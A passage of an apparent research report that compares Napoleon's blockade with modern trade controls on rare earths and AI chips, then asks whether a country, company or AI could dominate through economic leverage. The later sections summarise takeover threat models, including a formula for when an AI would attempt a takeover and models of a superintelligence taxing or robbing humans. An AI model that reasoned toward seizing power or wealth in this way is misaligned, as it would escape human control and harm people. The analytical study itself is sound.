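| American embargo on Britain, 1807–09 | Partly | Unclear; it cost about 5 per cent of American income | Leave American ships and sailors alone | Refused |
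| American import ban on Britain, 1811–12 | With difficulty | Unclear | Withdraw the Orders in Council | Granted, too late to prevent war |
| British grain blockade of Norway, 1812–13 | Only by small boats | Yes | By 1813, that Denmark give up Norway | Granted in January 1814, with a Swedish army in Danish territory |

The British government refused Napoleon but gave way to the Americans in June 1812. By then, British merchants had gone a year with few other customers, and the American demand was small compared with Napoleon's. Ministers also had other reasons, including hunger at home. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but these agree with the modern figures on the size of the demand, and they make it harder to dismiss the failure of 1806–14 as bad luck.

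### The blockade of Germany, 1914–18

Heckscher wrote his book in neutral Sweden in the winter of 1917–18, during what he called "a rather strict blockade", and his closing chapter compared the Napoleonic Wars with the First World War. He thought the Allies had chosen a much better target than Napoleon had, Germany's imports, because a country can't replace missing food or raw materials with credit or clever finance.

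Germany also depended more on imports than most countries had in Napoleon's time, when they produced nearly everything they could not live without. By 1914 it was importing between a fifth and a third of its food, depending on how one counts fodder and fertiliser. The producers were scattered over several continents, so nobody could have controlled them all by land, the way Napoleon had tried to control Europe's buyers, but their grain had to come by sea, where the British navy could stop it.

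Heckscher was most interested in how governments themselves had changed. In the Napoleonic sources, many officials say that nobody could enforce the decrees. When King Louis was reproached for Dutch smuggling, he asked why one did not also stop the skin from sweating. A century later, officials were more honest and had the telegraph and the railways. In several neutral countries, associations of importers guaranteed that goods would not go on to the enemy.

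His best evidence is about gold. In Ricardo's day it was illegal to export English coin, but people evaded the law so easily that it hardly affected the price. During the First World War, people in Germany and France handed in gold coins for paper money worth much less, and hardly anyone talked of smuggling the coins abroad, where they would have sold at a large profit.

Heckscher exaggerated how tight the blockade was. For more than two years, Dutch and Danish farmers sold much of their own food to Germany, and the Allies could put real pressure on the neutrals only after the United States entered the war in 1917. Britain had also planned a faster way to disrupt its enemies' economies, using its near monopoly of the communications that world trade relied on. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012), which describes this plan. In Lambert's account,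 ministers began to carry it out in August 1914 but drew back within weeks because it was hurting British business and angering the Americans.

Germans went hungry, and many died, but their government fought for more than four years and asked for an armistice only after its army had lost on the Western Front. Historians still disagree about how much the blockade contributed to Germany's defeat, partly because the German government made the food shortage worse by taking men, horses and nitrogen away from farming for the war. Hufbauer and his colleagues count the blockade as a success, but it cannot count as one under Pape's test because the Allies also won on the battlefield.

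The costs spread well beyond Germany. O'Rourke cites an estimate by Glick and Taylor that the trade disruption of the First World War was equivalent to a permanent loss of 2.74 per cent of national income for the countries at war and 2.09 per cent for neutrals. A state that applies trade pressure and needs neutrals to cooperate is therefore likely to hurt them almost as much as the countries at war.

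Heckscher thought economies had shown "a power of adaptation that was completely undreamt of", and that this should lower anyone's hopes of winning a war by blockade. German chemists, for example, made nitrates from the air after the British navy cut off supplies from Chile. The blockade of Germany had a better target than Napoleon's, command of the sea and far more capable officials, yet it still needed an army to force Germany to yield. Napoleon had none of these advantages, so his chances were poor.

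### China's controls on rare earths

Heckscher did allow that a state might still cut off some goods at the source, namely those that other countries needed badly but in small quantities, such as "certain special metals". Rare earths fit this description well. They are seventeen metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. The ores occur in many countries, but China does around nine-tenths of the refining and makes a similar share of the magnets.

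On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers were running short, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up the licences and the United States would lift some of its own export restrictions.

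In October China added five more metals and claimed control over some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. After he met President Xi at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States cut one of its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to more Chinese companies.

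China's pressure met the conditions for success far better than Napoleon's did. Its customers could not find another refiner within months. China earns little from the exports, so it lost little revenue by withholding them, and it needed no allies. Its demands were limited to tariffs and export rules, which a government can change without risking its survival. Both sides were applying pressure at once, so nobody can say exactly which threat led to which concession, but the shortage clearly gave the American government a reason to settle.

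Such leverage is likely to weaken with use. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China's rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for some weeks, and prices rose several times over. Japanese firms learned to use less of them, the Japanese government helped to finance an Australian producer, and the price then collapsed. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Refineries take years to build, though, so China keeps much of its advantage in the meantime.

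Traders also get around Chinese export controls. After China banned exports of antimony, another minor metal, to the United States in December 2024, American imports of it from Thailand and Mexico jumped, although neither country mines much. Thailand and Mexico were serving as intermediaries for antimony, as Heligoland and Gothenburg had for coffee under the Continental System.

### American controls on AI chips

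The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are meant to deny China a capability rather than win a concession. They succeed to the extent that Chinese developers and the Chinese military have less computing power than they would otherwise have had, whether or not the Chinese government changes its policies.

Leakage is therefore the main problem, and its extent was long disputed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after chips, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A June release from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, contrasted this claim with several prosecutions (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). One case concerned exports and attempted exports of $160 million in chips, and another concerned $510 million in diverted servers. Some of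 the alleged routes ran through Malaysia and Thailand.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly admitted this. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

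Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that it did not want them to look at some of the boxes in its data centres (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

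Smuggling chips, like smuggling sugar in 1810, is profitable whenever the price gap covers the risk. But chips are easier to police than sugar in one respect, because they can break down and Nvidia does not support or repair smuggled systems. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports Huang telling shareholders in June that data centres built on smuggled chips were a dead end. Nvidia has also developed software to help detect where its chips are, whereas London merchants could not trace a sack of coffee after it left Heligoland. Still, the prosecutions suggest that buyers think the chips are worth having even without repairs.

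Chips are harder to police in another respect, because developers can use them remotely. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said in his opening statement that Chinese developers were reportedly doing this with advanced American chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, prints the statement in full). Renting a chip in another country gives a developer much of the benefit of owning it, without a shipment that customs officers could find.

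Like Napoleon, the American government has sold exemptions. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, then its second most advanced chip, subject to a 25 per cent charge. On the same day, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*, the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a ring smuggling the chip. Napoleon similarly combined a tariff with a war on smugglers in 1810. Both cases raise doubt about whether the government wanted to stop the trade or profit from it.

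Two months later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reports that Nvidia confirmed an order only after months of uncertainty about the Chinese government's position.

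The delay is some evidence of how far China can find substitutes. Huang argued that same December that the restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI and that Chinese customers would refuse deliberately weakened chips (Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*). He had chips to sell, so his word alone is weak evidence. The Chinese government's hesitation is somewhat better evidence, because the government would have had little reason to hold back if its developers could not manage without the H200. It may also have been protecting Chinese chipmakers, who benefit when American competitors are absent, much as French cotton spinners did when British yarn was kept out. Or it may have accepted a real loss of computing power to avoid relying on a supplier that the American government could cut off again, which is the reasoning Hirschman would have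 recommended to a country in Bulgaria's position.

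## Could an AI win by economic leverage alone?

Governments use tariffs and export controls to win concessions or to slow a rival down. Some writers on AI consider a much larger possibility, that whoever leads in AI could come to dominate the world through growth and trade, without a war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead that large is a decisive strategic advantage. The leader could be:

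- a country, which outgrows all the others put together;
- a company, which does the same;
- AI systems themselves, which acquire most of the world's wealth by lawful trade.

Each version assumes at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task as well as a human. Some assume superintelligence, which would far surpass humans. None of them relies on the history of the Continental System, so the comparisons with Napoleon are this report's own inferences.

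### How a country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), a post he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson argues that AGI could make this possible. Today a country cannot quickly turn its output into more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, because its output would pay for more chips and machines, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, a pattern called superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

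He illustrates the pattern with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y(t) is a country's output at time t, Y0 is its output at the start, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k times its current output, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries with the same growth rate would keep the same relative size for ever.

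Suppose k is 1 and two countries start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. They neither trade with each other nor copy each other. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

Shortly afterwards, at t = 1.67, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe growth for a limited time. The argument holds without infinite growth. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

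The follower's output in the table nearly triples by t = 1.6, so being outgrown is quite different from being blockaded. A country that has only fallen behind has not yet lost anything that would force it to obey.

### Blocs and supply chains

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries do trade, and a group of countries trading freely grows like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but its future share depends heavily on whether other countries trade with one another. Under the equation, if they all did, the American share would fall to 10 per cent by t = 1. If the rest of the world instead consisted of five equal economies isolated from one another, the American share would rise to 74 per cent by t = 3.8.

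To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could get there through its lead in AI. He points out that Britain's share of world output once increased eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of the total. This precedent is weak because Britain's share rose from 1 to only 8 per cent, and by Davidson's own dates that took from 1500 to 1900.

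A bloc could reach half more easily. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, though the bloc would fall below half if it lost even Australia, its smallest member. Members would also have reason to be nervous, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or AI that let members make promises they could not break, might hold a bloc together.

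No country makes everything it needs, either. Cutting-edge chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and an America that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson is unconvinced by this objection. He argues that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total and could still outgrow the others. The leader might also decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate a deal that preserved its lead.

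His example assumes that everyone loses the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third and the others' only to a half, a leader with 60 per cent of total output would drop to 50 per cent. Who loses more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace. Difficulty of replacement was also the main question about Baltic hemp and American grain.

### How fast technology would spread

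The objection that troubles Davidson most is technological diffusion, in which followers copy, buy or steal technology that the leader had to discover. If copying were so easy that both countries' growth rates depended on their combined output, then under the equation their shares would stay fixed at 60 and 40 per cent. With partial copying, the leader would still pull ahead, but it would have to grow much more to reach the same share.

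He gives several reasons to expect copying. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can train their own models on the answers of a model they have access to, and they can take apart the robots they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by helping, say, German workers build better robots in German factories. Competition between those companies might even leave most of the profit in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making a very large number of profitable sales.

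The best reply is that faster progress would make a short lead worth more. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) supposes that AI brings progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A three-year lead would then be worth 30 to 300 years of progress at the earlier pace. He argues that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because humans would still do them, in companies and governments much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier.

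He also explains how a project could stay ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. As an invented example, suppose researchers publish 50 discoveries a year, while the leading project keeps another 12 to itself and its closest rival keeps another 10. After three years, the leader can use 186 discoveries and the rival 180, although the rest of the world made most of them.

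Kokotajlo's reply works best if the copiers have only human engineers. If they have AI a few months behind the leader's, or rent the leader's own, AI speeds up the copying too. It also matters whether the leader sells its technology. In 2019 Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, which was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, as evidence that a leading project could run on investors' money and keep its discoveries private. Since then, the leading developers have sold access to their models widely.

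Britain's experience supports both sides. As Kokotajlo notes, England tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. He thinks an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project. On the other hand, getting a design was much quicker than learning to use it well. The French had plans of the British spinning machines before 1806, yet their spinners were still far less productive half a century later.

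More recently, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI erode far faster than talk of an arms race assumes, perhaps mainly because computing has become so much more efficient. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but not over rivals only slightly behind. It also doubts that developers could quickly secure their secrets. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on the security scale it uses, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

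A temporary lead could be enough for dominance if a country used it to claim resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes. Davidson considers this a separate route. Claiming these resources could make a lead permanent, but it would increase the lead only if the first country to arrive could take more than its share, which other countries would have strong reasons to prevent.

He ends up unsure whether diffusion would stop an American-led bloc from passing 90 per cent of world output. He thinks the bloc would need a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion.

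### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely to outgrow the world, but finds the idea "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by being the first to automate AI research and then buying up most of the world's computing power. It would then have to build more factories, machines, robots and other physical capital than everyone else owned, before its rivals caught up.

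The world's productive capital is worth around $400 trillion. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left. If its robots and factories could double in number every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. He originally expected a doubling to take about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that the company might have much more capable AI by then than he had assumed, so faster doubling was more plausible.

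A company's one advantage over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that helps a competitor. But it operates under a government's laws. That government would see the company's industrial strength turning into potential military strength and, as Davidson says, would have strong reasons to intervene. Hamburg's merchants had plenty of British goods, but French soldiers held the city and made it pay to keep the goods. A company that owned most of the world's robots would be harder to rob, but it would be vulnerable in the months before that, when it owned very few.

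### Would AI systems rather get rich than take over?

Much writing about AI risk concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own and seize power to achieve them. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that having some use for power isn't enough to make this rational. An AI would compare its best plan for taking over with its best alternative that did not involve taking over. Carlsmith uses words and diagrams, but the comparison can take the form of a rule. The AI attempts a takeover if

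p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > B,

where p is its chance of success, A is how much it values having taken over, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, F is how bad a failed attempt would be, and B is how much it values the peaceful alternative. With invented values of A = 100, I = 10, F = 50 and B = 60, it would need a 79 per cent chance of success before trying.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in a comment on the essay that lawful trade would often serve an AI better than war. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. War is wasteful, and conspirators may be found out or lose. Other AIs would also have reasons to resist, so he thinks a future war would more likely have humans and AIs on both sides than set all AIs against all humans.

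Some people therefore want to give AIs legal rights, so that peaceful trade becomes a real option for them:

- Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes legal freedoms that would let AIs pursue their goals openly.
- Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, favour rights to own property, make contracts and bring tort claims. They think repeated small transactions would make peace the better strategy for both sides, but they warn that catastrophic conflict could still happen.
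- In the podcast episode AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property would be more reluctant to revolt. He works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

The case for trade is weaker if an AI cares little for anything humans would let it have. One Alignment Forum commenter on Carlsmith's essay guessed that such an AI would value the peaceful alternative at close to zero. If B is 0 in the example above, a 36 per cent chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

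The rule also changes if the AI is so powerful that it can easily take over in many ways. In a later essay, Carlsmith explains that such an AI could ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it did not mind using, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough reason to take over. But he doubts that the first superintelligence would necessarily be in that position, because it would arrive in a world full of slightly weaker AIs, some guarding it and others working for rival developers.

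Barnett argues that AIs might not use violence, but his argument gives humans less assurance that they would stay in control. He accepts that AIs might lawfully end up with almost all the wealth, and he does not think this would be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same discussion that AIs in that position might use legal means to reduce humans' rights and then their numbers, until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve.

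An AI with a bank account also depends on the bank, the courts and the people who could change the law to protect its wealth. That wealth gives it control only if they cannot or will not take it away. This is an inference from how property works, not a point made in the exchange, but it applies to both Barnett's optimism and his critics' fears.

### When a superintelligence would trade instead of steal

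The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain an AI that cared nothing for humans and wanted what they owned. His example is an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips. He makes the humans' position worse in stages:

1. **They can punish theft.** They might fine the AI or limit its electricity and computing power. The AI trades if it expects them to do so, which they will if punishing it costs less than putting up with the theft.
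2. **They can't punish it, but they can leave.** Several equally strong AIs control different areas. Each "skims" some zinc but leaves enough to keep its humans from moving to a rival.
3. **They can't leave.** A single dominant AI taxes them, because humans who lose everything have no reason to produce more.
4. **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** The humans produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays in advance.

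For the second and third cases, the AI leaves people something if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

S is what the AI gets by taking everything at once, s is what it gets in each period after that, and T is what it gets each period if it skims or taxes instead. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then prefers taxing to stealing if δ is above two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing for ever is worth 400 today and stealing is worth 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110.

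Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it would not die of old age. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't enforce rules, can't leave, and face an impatient AI.

His result depends on both the AI's patience and the assumption that T is larger than s, meaning that the AI gets more from productive humans than it would after robbing them. If the AI could run the mines better with its own machines, s might be larger than T, and then no amount of patience would make it prefer taxes. Thompson argues that humans would still have a comparative advantage in dull work, because the AI's time would be worth more elsewhere. That gives the AI a reason to employ humans only as long as their work is worth more than the land, energy and metals they use.

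Even on his assumptions, the AI trades fairly only in the first and last cases. In the other two it rules and takes what it likes, although it benefits from keeping people productive. This would hardly count as winning by economic leverage alone, because the AI can collect its tax only if humans can't resist.

### If the AI leader is like Napoleon

One could compare the leader in AI with Napoleon, since both would be trying to dominate others by controlling what they could trade. In this comparison, the failure of the Continental System is a warning about economic leverage.

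Buyers look for substitutes. Some American companies, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, already use Chinese models with downloadable weights, which are cheap and easy to customise. If American companies will use a rival country's models to save money, a foreign government that lost access to American models could use them too.

Developers gain little of the leverage Napoleon wanted when customers rely on models they can download. A developer can withhold its next model, but it cannot easily take back one that a customer already has. This concerns models that are fairly close in ability, so it is weak evidence about a world in which only one country had superintelligence.

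A leader trying to outgrow the world would also have to forbid trade that its own people and allies wanted, as Napoleon did. Davidson points out that a sale of advanced technology benefits both the seller and the buyer, while the harm of a smaller national lead falls on nobody in particular. French wine merchants and Dutch shipowners had the same reason to ignore the blockade. Napoleon's allies deserted when they could, and he undermined the ban himself by selling exemptions. A bloc with 50.5 per cent of world output could withstand very little of this behaviour.

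Pressure on trade can also lead to war. Alexander considered attacking the Duchy of Warsaw before Napoleon could attack him. A country that expected a rival to outgrow it within a few years would have a similar reason to strike early. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but the omission matters because some countries have nuclear weapons. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's and vastly larger than North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either.

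Outgrowing other countries and having leverage over them also require opposite policies. A leader outgrows them by keeping its technology to itself, but, as Hirschman described, it gains leverage by selling them so much that they cannot do without it. A country that had never bought the leader's AI would lose nothing if the leader cut it off. The leader could try to do both by renting out its AI without revealing how it worked, but customers could train their own AI on its answers and take apart any robots they bought.

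### If the AI leader is like Britain

A popular AI could also resemble Britain, which sold goods that almost everyone wanted. Governments that try to ban or limit the AI would then resemble Napoleon, who tried to keep those goods out.

Governments may not be able to contain a useful AI simply by closing their markets to it. British goods got past Napoleon's embargo because customers, smugglers, customs officers and allied rulers all gained from letting them in. A useful AI could win over the same kinds of people. Anyone with an internet connection could use it, without the warehouses that British traders needed on Heligoland. Each government that refused it would also fear falling behind those that did not, a stronger pressure than the discontent caused by keeping out coffee.

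But demand for its goods did not give Britain control over its customers. The United States, one of its largest markets, declared war on it in 1812. Some customers also became less dependent on Britain. Saxon and French manufacturers who could not get British yarn learned to spin their own, and some kept the business after the blockade ended.

Britain could not have beaten Napoleon with its wealth alone either. Its taxes and credit let it survive the blockade, and its subsidies helped pay for the coalitions, but Russian, Prussian and Austrian soldiers drove the French out of Germany while Wellington's army attacked from Spain. This suggests that an AI everyone wanted to trade with would be very hard to shut out, but would still need armed allies or its own armed force to overcome a government that refused to give in.

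### Speed, chips and cleverness

Neither reading applies directly to advanced AI. Economies grew slowly in 1806, so people had time to adapt. British exporters found new customers in Brazil within about a year of losing old ones in Germany. If a leader's economy doubled every month, a rival that took a year to find a substitute would face an economy about 4,000 times as large as before. The adaptability that saved Britain would then help the rival very little. But the leader would struggle to grow that fast, because it too would need mines, power stations and machines from elsewhere. The comparison therefore depends most on Davidson's doubling times, which nobody has measured.

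An AI is also more exposed than Britain was. Britain grew most of its own food and had a navy to protect its imports of the rest, whereas an AI runs on chips and electricity that other people control at first. Clancy and Naugle (2026) write in *AI Sovereignty* that states are pursuing independent control of their AI despite the enormous cost, and that rivals can attack the systems behind it directly, as Iran did when it targeted data centres with drones, or indirectly through hacking, economic coercion and diplomacy.

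A country with AI could defend its data centres with an army, but AI systems acting for themselves would depend on the people who ran the power supply, at least until they had their own robots and chip factories. By then they would no longer be relying on leverage alone, because they could keep running even if everyone else stopped trading with them.

Avoiding Napoleon's mistakes might not be enough for a superintelligence to succeed. The table gives a judgement, based on the history, of how far better thinking could have helped him.

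| Napoleon's problem | Could a cleverer ruler have solved it? |
|---|---|
| He thought that a loss of gold would break British credit | Yes. The Bank of England had stopped redeeming its notes in 1797 |
| He attacked Britain's exports more than its supplies | Partly. He could have withheld Baltic hemp and grain, but not American grain |
| He sold licences while telling his allies to obey | Yes, if he could do without the revenue |
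| His allies lost money by enforcing the ban | Partly. He could have let them sell in France, but not given the Dutch their overseas trade back |
| Customs officers took bribes | Partly, with better pay and supervision |
| Britain controlled the sea | No, not without years of building ships and training crews |
| Britain preferred the blockade to his peace terms | Only by asking for less |

Some of the solvable problems did not need much cleverness, and officials such as Beugnot and Mollien understood them, but Napoleon did not listen. A superintelligence might listen better, and it could find openings that no adviser of the time would have seen. It might also be far more persuasive than Napoleon, which would help most with wavering allies.

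But the remaining problems came from what other people wanted and controlled. The merchants, Tsar Alexander and the British cabinet would have kept pursuing their own interests however well Napoleon reasoned. Unless an AI had a very large lead, its opponents would probably have capable AIs advising them too. And a cleverer Napoleon might have decided against the blockade and settled for a peace that Britain could accept, which is close to what Barnett expects a sensible AI to do.
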